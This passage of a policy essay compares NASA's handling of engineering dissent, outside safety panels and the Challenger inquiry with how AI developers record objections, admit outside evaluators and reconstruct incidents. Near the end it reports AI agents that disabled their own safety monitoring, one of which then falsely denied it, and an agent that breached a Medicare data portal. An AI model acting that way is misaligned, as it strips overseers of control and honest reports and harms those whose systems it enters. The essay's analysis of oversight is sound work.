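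One official told investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", Roulette reported for Reuters. That is surprising, given that NASA had a written procedure. SpaceQ (2026) lists overlapping roles among the Commercial Crew Program, the space station program and Boeing as one of the report's findings. This overlap may have made the procedure hard to use, because people can't easily appeal to the next level when they disagree about who that is.

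Rominger and the investigators may both have been partly right. Staff spoke up and prevailed, but they suffered personally for it in ways an observer could easily miss. The procedure also did not prevent the original launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without settling whether they could withstand the heat. It is unclear whether anyone formally dissented from that decision.

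### Channels for dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI promises to document the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, but the Preparedness Framework does not appear to require a statement from dissenting members. If five members favoured a release and two opposed it, the chief executive might receive only a recommendation to go ahead.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for feedback from internal teams on its capability and safeguards reports, partly to find weaknesses before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. This let critics raise objections, but the process was looser than NASA's and included no joint statement or appeal. The policy also promised that Anthropic would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. A year earlier, Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity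 if they refused to sign such agreements. After an outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms.

Both companies have channels for reporting violations of their frameworks, which are useful when someone has broken a rule. O'Connor and Scolese thought NASA's managers had misjudged a risk, and did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule. Similarly, an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no violation to report if the company has run every required test.

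Published reviews come closer to NASA's joint statement. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, along with reviews by METR and an internal team. Both reviews broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the argument. Readers could compare the company's case with the objections, which they can't do with a SAG recommendation. However, the reviews came out months after the models did, so they could influence only later decisions.

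### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, they published a letter disputing the company's reasons. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch for this detail.

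OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

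*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the further details the researchers gave to support their side. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

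Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. Both accounts could also be true, because people can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, particularly those that could help an attacker.

More broadly, the letter claimed that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. The three had lost their jobs and were in dispute with the company, so their account is not neutral, but the fear is plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly which communications broke its rules, so an employee who deals with outside evaluators may decide to tell them less. A clear written rule on what staff can share with evaluators would reduce that problem, even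 if OpenAI never discloses the details of the three cases.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the company's officers and directors.

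The law's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, so it might not protect an employee for what they told METR. It would also do little to protect someone who thinks a release is unwise but does not expect a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Other employment laws may cover some of these cases.

Whistleblower laws mainly deal with retaliation. They can help an employee who has lost a job, but they don't require a chief executive to read the employee's objection before releasing a model.

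### Being heard, recorded or able to block

These procedures give people different powers:

| Who objects | Right to be heard | Right to a record | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member of a NASA team | Yes, up to the Administrator | Yes, with the decision on the dissent | No |
| NASA technical authority | Yes | Yes | Can withhold concurrence, but the Administrator can overrule |
| Member of OpenAI's SAG | Yes, within the group | For the group's reasoning; no stated right for a minority | No |
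| OpenAI employee | Can report violations | No stated right to a place in the release file | No |
| Anthropic employee | Can report violations, anonymously if they wish | The company documents reports and findings | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, May 2025 | Yes | Not specified for a disagreement | Shared the decision with the chief executive |

The right to be heard is the easiest for an organisation to grant and to undermine. Starliner's engineers had almost unlimited meetings, but some concluded that there was no point in speaking. A right to have objections recorded makes them harder for managers to ignore, because someone may later ask how the managers answered them.

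A written dissent could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer that staff settle disagreements orally. The risk is smaller for NASA because it is a public agency. An AI developer could reduce the risk by keeping dissents confidential unless a regulator or court required disclosure, but outsiders could not then use them to judge the release.

A veto is the strongest protection against a determined executive, but whoever holds it may hesitate to use it when the case is close. O'Connor thought the ramps were only just in the unacceptable range. If his "no-go" had automatically cancelled the flight, he might have voted "go". Giving one group a veto could also encourage everyone else to leave safety to that group. For most disagreements, mandatory escalation to a named person who must answer in writing seems a better default. A veto makes more sense where a mistake would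 be irreversible, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download.

### Whether recorded dissent changes decisions

NASA's training slides state that there are "numerous examples" of dissenting opinions leading to improvements. NASA has an interest in thinking so, and the cases above support a weaker claim. Objections stopped STS-119 in February 2009 and helped to keep Starliner's crew off the capsule, but written dissent was not clearly the deciding factor in either case. The STS-119 objections came in answer to a poll at the review. Kohut and Cohen quote one participant, Joyce Seriale-Grush, who was disappointed by the missing data but said that "people listened to us", which had not always happened before. NASA flew STS-121 even though two senior officials had put their opposition in writing.

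Experiments also suggest that disagreement helps when people voice it. In 2006 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started divided did better, even when nobody had initially favoured the best candidate. But the participants had no careers at stake, and the experiment did not test whether recording disagreement helps.

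The real cases are also a biased sample. Investigators study objections that managers overruled before an accident, and NASA's magazines celebrate objections that worked. An objection that led to one more test may never become public. Some managers may also change a plan because they expect a dissent, so the procedure can work without anyone filing one.

NASA could test the claim better than anyone else because it has required programs to keep these records for years. It could count how many formal dissents changed the decision, how many led to extra tests or safeguards, and how many were overruled without either. No such count seems to have been published. OpenAI could begin collecting similar evidence by attaching any minority view to the SAG's recommendation, along with the chief executive's written answer.

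## Outside bodies with access to the records

An objection in a company's files is little use to the public if no outsider can read it. NASA has had a permanent outside safety panel since the 1960s, but the panel never examined the booster joint. AI developers now give some outside evaluators access under contract, and several laws require developers to send documents to officials.

### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

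On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Congress then created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's safety studies and plans and advise its Administrator on hazards. The panel could criticise a launch but had no power to stop it. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the law allowed up to nine members, up to four of them from NASA. The panel's staff were full-time NASA employees.

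The panel began reviewing the Shuttle in 1971 and increasingly concentrated on how NASA managed the program. After the first flight it looked at many specific subjects, including brakes, tires, the external tank, the booster motors' nozzles and a new type of motor case. The Commission found no indication that the panel had studied the design of the booster joint or the joint's problems in flight. It concluded that the panel's work was "not sufficiently specific and immediate" to prevent the accident, but that nobody could expect a body with such a broad remit to find everything.

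The Commission wanted a second panel that would work closely on Shuttle flight safety. NASA used to have such a panel, the Crew Safety Panel, which drew most of its members from Johnson Space Center and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. A program directive had created it, and NASA expected to need it only until the test flights ended. In 1981 its chairman retired and NASA merged it into another group, which did not take over its work.

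The advisory panel's basis in law kept it in existence but did not protect its members. In 2002 its outgoing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the Shuttle's safety, mainly because NASA was putting off spending on it. Around that time NASA replaced five of the nine members. Some of them later told The New York Times that the agency had wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had wanted newer expertise. After the Columbia accident, Congress and others criticised the panel as ineffective, and all nine members resigned in September 2003. NASA revised the charter that November and appointed a new panel to report quarterly. Since 2005 the panel has also had to report annually to Congress.

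The panel can still misjudge what is happening inside NASA. In August 2024 one of its members, Kent Rominger, said that the culture around Starliner appeared healthy. But the panel can also be right at a useful moment, as in February 2026, when it warned that NASA's plan for Artemis III, then meant to be a Moon landing, involved too many things that nobody had done before. Within days NASA changed the mission to a test in Earth orbit. The agency must already have been working on that change, so it is hard to tell how much the warning mattered.

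### Evaluators under contract

AI developers have no equivalent panel. They rely mostly on private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. These evaluators' contracts with developers determine what they can see and what they can tell the public.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing and had to keep the contract terms and their results from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings.

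OpenAI left a good record of one review under this system. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside experts to check how it had tested whether someone could retrain the models to help with biological or cyber attacks. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Few of the decisions described so far, at NASA or at AI developers, came with a public response to each recommendation.

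The terms vary even for the same evaluator. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about it. By contrast, the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's controls and habits as much as on the model. Outsiders can judge those controls and habits only from inside the company.

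Anthropic has gone furthest toward giving outside bodies access to its records. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

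The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

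Readers have to trust METR's judgement because so much of the evidence is missing, though METR has shown some independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No outsider ever challenged Marshall in public like this about the O-rings. But METR's challenge came almost four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had released several newer models.

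### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Ten days later the company published the subjects it wanted them to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included the company's safety cases, whether staff had followed the conditions in them, and whether training rewarded deception.

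OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run |
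| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the rules. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. They can examine a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, along with selected tests, many records of past runs and documents from safety cases. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused.

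Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can tell the public if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because OpenAI's worst known incident involved unreleased models. The committee will receive the full report, so someone outside OpenAI's management will at least see those findings.

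Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule guards against publishing office rumours. But much of what the public knows about the night before Challenger's launch comes from what Thiokol's engineers told the Commission. Under Apollo's rule, an investigator would have needed Thiokol's confirmation or other evidence before publishing their accounts.

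Employees may also be reluctant to talk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI had dismissed a researcher only weeks earlier in a dispute over his contacts with METR, so cautious employees might avoid the assessors.

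OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, but the pilot does not yet deliver what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but also concluded that the company had not kept the promise.

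The scope was still in dispute in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The small news site describes this as OpenAI narrowing the pilot, but Apollo had already said that the original terms fell short of its standards, so Apollo and OpenAI may have understood those terms differently. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had called its right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement, and it is now using that right.

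### Government testers and the EU AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, including OpenAI's. Few private evaluators can match their expertise, particularly on weapons and hacking. But they depend on developers' cooperation, and neither appears to have legal power to demand a company's release file or block a model.

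The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and it can test the models itself. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the office, has also been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. There seems to be no public case of it doing so, and the procedure would probably be too slow to stop a release at the last minute.

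### What developers must publish, send and keep

Four sets of rules now require some developers to create records and share them with officials:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026. Large developers must review their published safety framework every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and any part outsiders played in it. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
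- **New York's RAISE Act**, in force from January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, also in force from January 2027. It is similar to the other two, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These start in 2028.
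- **The EU's Code of Practice.** Developers who sign it send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, normally before the model goes on the market. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They may have to publish summaries, but not the full documents.

OpenAI describes an incident response plan for meeting such deadlines, under which staff check each incident against the reporting laws. However, the countdown to a deadline can start late if the company is slow to recognise its part in an incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for OpenAI's non-profit to keep control of the company, says OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

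The rules on keeping records are less demanding than those on reporting. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under California's law must keep the redacted information for five years. That requirement does not cover everything that the people who approved a release read or wrote. New York's legislature first passed a bill requiring developers to keep their full safety protocols and test records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it now appears to follow the five-year rule. Illinois's auditors will need to see records every year, which should make it harder for a company to discard them early.

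The EU's code sets the longest retention period, requiring developers to keep a model's documentation, including its evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after release and incident records for at least five. A five-year rule would have preserved the waiver for Challenger's joint, which NASA approved less than three years before the accident. But engineers had first seen the joint open under pressure in 1977, more than eight years before the accident, and only a ten-year rule would have guaranteed that the record of that test was kept. AI models change faster than rockets, but a flaw in a company's training methods or monitoring could last through many models.

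Most of this material is not public. Californians cannot use the state's public records law to obtain the reports developers submit, although the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. An official might therefore notice a pattern that journalists and researchers could not see.

### The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI has obligations that other developers don't. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The company must also publish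 a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, with the first due about a year after the agreement.

The committee's power to halt releases has had some effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested the delay of two models and that its requests for more information had held up others. He reported no resistance from the company. His testimony is stronger evidence that the check works than anything in OpenAI's frameworks. But the coalition notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted, so outsiders can't judge whether it should have requested more delays or fewer.

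The committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for them on overseeing the company. NASA had a similar weakness in 1986. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his staff of 20 worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth.

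The committee is also not fully separate from the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of OpenAI, reports that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who served only the non-profit. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline.

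The site also reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, formally demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about their safety incidents. Such investigators don't need a company's consent, but they usually start after something has gone wrong, as the Challenger investigators did.

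### The outside bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Who chooses the topics | Access to internal documents | Freedom to publish | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's advisory panel | Act of Congress | The panel, NASA and Congress | Broad, with help from NASA staff | Public annual report | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | Agreed with Anthropic | Employee-like | Main conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | None |
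| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreements | Agreed with OpenAI | Selected models and records | Subject to redaction; Transluce cannot cover internal-only models | None |
| UK and US institutes | Mostly voluntary agreements | Agreed with developers | What developers provide | Limited by confidentiality | None |
| EU AI Office | AI Act and Code of Practice | The office, within the act | Can demand documents and test models | Limited by confidentiality | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
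| State officials and auditors | State laws | Mostly set by the laws | Required reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Anonymised summaries in California | Can seek fines, but have no veto over releases |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Agreements with OpenAI and their general powers | The attorneys general | Can investigate | OpenAI must publish an annual report | Indirect, through the non-profit's committee |

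### Whether a legal right to access would help

A company can withdraw access that depends on its consent. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the two sides have not settled the details of the larger assessment they plan for 2027. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company's legal framework says only that it "may" seek outside input. A company might benefit from the power to withdraw access without ever using it, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to. METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests that evaluators can resist this pressure, but the disagreement was mild and did not threaten a release.

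NASA's advisory panel outlived the Crew Safety Panel because only Congress could abolish it, but this legal protection did not ensure that it would examine every serious risk. When Challenger was lost, the panel had existed for almost 19 years and had been reviewing the Shuttle for about 15, but it had not studied the booster joint. Its members could have asked about the O-rings, but they had too many other subjects to cover and apparently no reason to pick that one.

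Someone reading Marshall's problem reports would have had reason for concern. Inspectors found only one case of O-ring damage in a field joint during the first nine Shuttle flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth to the 25th had some. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, said that if his staff had assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you". A reviewer would have needed only access to the files and time to look for patterns, not a large team or legal power. In this respect, METR's position inside Anthropic is better than the panel's was at NASA.

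A narrow scope can help too. The Commission thought that a panel needed a focused set of responsibilities to work well, which supports assigning each of OpenAI's assessors a different subject. But it matters who sets the limits. METR can follow a suspicion anywhere within its chosen training run, but needs OpenAI's permission to follow it into another run. In 1985, an assessor limited to the shuttle booster's nozzle joint might have reported on it very well without examining the field joint, which failed on Challenger in January 1986.

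Audits required by law won't necessarily solve this problem. If an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a badly designed rule will pass as long as staff obey it. Such an auditor would have caught Marshall's failure to tell Level II about the launch constraint, but might have accepted the waivers, since each had a reason and an authorised person's initials.

The two approaches would work better together. A law could guarantee that some outside evaluator always has access and prevent a developer from dismissing one for an unwelcome finding. The evaluator would still decide which files to read. The law could also require developers to answer each recommendation in writing, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks of trade secrets and dangerous information, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted that risk with evaluators they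 trust.

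## Reconstructing a decision afterwards

After an accident, investigators have to reconstruct what people knew and decided from records written at the time and people's later memories. The Challenger investigators had plenty of both and made their evidence available for others to check. No public investigation of an AI release seems to have produced nearly as much evidence that others can check.

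### The Commission's powers and files

President Ronald Reagan set up the Commission on 3 February 1986, six days after the accident, and gave it 120 days to find the probable cause and recommend changes. He ordered federal agencies to supply the information it needed, as far as the law allowed. His order did not mention subpoenas, but Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, says the Commission could demand every document about the boosters and require contractors' staff to testify. Thiokol had a reason to cooperate even without a subpoena, because NASA was a major customer. A 2005 federal law lets commissions on human space flight accidents subpoena witnesses.

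At first the Commission expected to oversee NASA's own investigation. On 10 February, in a closed session, its members learned that Thiokol had initially recommended against the launch. Five days later the chairman, William Rogers, announced that the decision process "may have been flawed", and that the Commission had asked NASA to keep the people involved in that process off its investigating teams. From then on, the Commission ran its own investigation. The Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986) lists FBI agents, military officers and a Justice Department lawyer among the staff. Members and staff interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 6,300 documents, totalling more than 122,000 pages.

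The Justice Department helped to organise the investigation's records. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, every written request to NASA had a number showing its date and its place among that day's requests, and NASA logged each one under a separate number, so either side could spot a request that nobody had answered. Within a week of receiving a document, staff numbered and microfilmed every page and added the document to a searchable index. A second database held the full text of the hearings and interviews, so investigators could search everything the witnesses had said for a single phrase.

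### Checking witnesses against documents

Investigators discovered the launch constraint through a reference number. An investigator interviewing staff at Thiokol learned that the company compiled a monthly report on unresolved problems. One entry gave the reference number of a report in Marshall's tracking system. Marshall searched its files and found separate records for the damage on flights 41-B and 51-B. The 51-B record contained the constraint and its six waivers.

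By then the public hearings were over, so the Commission called witnesses to a closed session on 2 May. It gave them a book of 39 tabbed documents, and a staff investigator read the important passages into the record before the questions began. The Commission later published the transcript.

Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint, but the Commission found the reference number of Marshall's record, A09288, in the company's letters. The letters support an inference that testimony alone would not have: Thiokol had the means to find out about the constraint, and at least one person there had handled the number. This doesn't prove that the witnesses lied, since people often copy a reference without reading the file. Brian Russell testified that he thought the problem was no different from earlier O-ring damage, which is believable.

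Documents could also support a witness's account. Lawrence Mulloy and Lawrence Wear testified that the staff who ran the tracking system had closed the O-ring problem by mistake on 23 January. Marshall's separate record for the field joint has the same closure entry and date. Thiokol had sent Marshall one letter asking it to close all the O-ring problems, so the identical entries more likely came from staff working through that letter than from engineers reassessing each joint.

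### The caucus without minutes

The most serious gap in the record is the half-hour on 27 January when Thiokol muted the line and reversed its recommendation. No minutes or recording appear to exist, and the Commission reconstructed the discussion from the participants' testimony. Allan McDonald took notes that night, but he was in Florida and could not hear the discussion. Joseph Kilminster's handwritten page and signed fax record the managers' conclusion but not the argument that led to it.

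The participants agreed on much of what happened but disagreed on some important points. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Roger Boisjoly recalled that as soon as someone pressed the mute button, Jerald Mason said they had to make a management decision. If so, Mason had set the direction before the engineers spoke again. Mason described a second look at the data. He and Robert Lund remembered the managers' final discussion as calm and rational, while Boisjoly thought the managers were under great pressure. Minutes could have established when Mason made his remark, but not how much pressure he felt.

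It is also hard to know what the quieter engineers thought. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room spoke in favour of launching, but added that some people had since said they would support the decision. Vaughan counted 15 working engineers on the teleconference and found that the Commission had called as witnesses only the seven who opposed the launch. A poll by name before the managers conferred would have shown whether the engineers were divided.

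The Commission sensibly recommended that NASA record its flight readiness reviews and Mission Management Team meetings, but this would not have covered a contractor's private discussion with the line on mute.

### Vaughan's second reading

The Commission's papers went to the National Archives, along with sound recordings of most of the interviews and hearings. The interview records were especially valuable because nearly 60 percent of the people its investigators interviewed had never testified before the Commission. Vaughan could read what they had said and compare it with what they had written years earlier.

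Diane Vaughan began her research on the Challenger launch decision with newspaper accounts of the hearings. When the Commission's summary volume came out, she treated it as primary evidence, which she later considered a mistake. In the 13th month of her research, she examined three supposed rule violations in depth and concluded that NASA's managers had followed the rules in all three. She then went through the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 in order, which the Commission had not had time to do. Its members had often searched the database for a name or keyword, so they found the right page but not the pages that explained it.

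Feynman was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on charts about the boosters. Vaughan found it on charts for other parts of the Shuttle too, and then found a 1981 NASA document called *The Acceptable Risk Process*. It explained that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and that they had to decide before each launch whether to accept it. The phrase therefore meant that engineers had completed a required step. This answers the charge that the booster staff were unusually reckless, but Feynman was still right that their argument about O-ring erosion was bad.

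Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. The chapter on the teleconference shocked some of them, because neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever brought all the participants together to compare their memories. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is fair in one respect, because he had tried to act differently, and an explanation based on culture can make it seem that nobody could have done so.

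### OpenAI's board crisis and the lawsuits

The closest thing to a Challenger inquiry at an AI company began after OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The law firm WilmerHale, working for a committee of the board, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed almost five times as many documents as the Rogers Commission collected. OpenAI published only a short summary of the findings in March 2024. The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and ruled out concerns about product safety as the cause.

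Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit makes that summary look incomplete. Mira Murati testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the joint safety board with Microsoft. In Keach Hagey's account, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. The summary could still be right about the firing, because directors might distrust an executive's word about a safety review without thinking the model dangerous. But someone investigating that release would want the messages between Altman, Murati and the lawyer, and the summary doesn't show whether WilmerHale had them.

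A lawsuit can reveal documents a company would rather keep private, but it is an unreliable way to reconstruct a release decision. The parties look for evidence that helps their case, judges can keep exhibits sealed, and many suits settle before trial. In Musk's lawsuit, the safety reviews came up mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty.

| Reconstruction | Who controlled it | Main evidence | What outsiders received |
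|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | A presidential commission | NASA and contractor files, interviews, sworn testimony | Report, transcripts and a public archive |
| OpenAI's board crisis | A committee of OpenAI's board | Company documents and interviews | A short summary |
| Musk's lawsuit | The parties and the court | Internal messages and sworn testimony | Trial testimony and unsealed exhibits |
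| OpenAI's agent incidents, 2026 | OpenAI | Its own records | Accounts written by the company |

### OpenAI's incident accounts and the Medicare breach

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Marshall never volunteered similar information about the O-rings to the public. For the network incident of 20 September, OpenAI also disclosed how many minutes passed before its monitors detected it and how long staff took to stop the job.

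Software makes this kind of timeline easier to establish. Developers can log each command an agent runs, whereas the Challenger investigators had to infer how the joint behaved from film, telemetry and wreckage. If the company has kept the exact version of the model, with its instructions and tools, an investigator can also run it again. The model may act differently each time, so the investigator would need many runs, and even those might not reproduce a rare event.

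An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the logs. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Investigators would have to check an agent's statements against the logs, much as the Commission checked Mulloy's testimony against the readiness reviews.

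These accounts mainly describe what the agents did. To reconstruct a release decision, an investigator would also need to know who gave an agent its access, what that person was told about the risk, and whether anyone objected. OpenAI chooses which of these details to publish.

The Medicare case shows why dates matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government was not told until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

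To judge the delay, an investigator would have to establish when OpenAI's staff first noticed the activity, when they realised whose portal it was, and when someone decided to tell the government. Those dates would show whether the company took months to notice the breach and needs better monitoring, or noticed at once and kept quiet, which is a different problem. The Challenger files make this distinction possible, for instance by showing that the damage on flight 51-B went unnoticed for almost two months because Thiokol had not yet taken the joint apart.

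### Chat messages, deleted drafts and legal powers

Much of what the Commission needed was in memos and signed forms. At a software company, people may settle the same questions in a chat channel. A chat log could be more useful to investigators, because it records doubts and half-formed arguments that people would leave out of a memo. If Thiokol's managers had held their caucus in writing, the order of events would be clear.

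But chats are easy to lose. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats relevant to an antitrust suit by Epic Games, a video game company. Google's system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, sent other directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman before the board fired him. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo survived, and Musk's lawyers questioned him about it, but a preservation policy should not rely on records surviving by chance.

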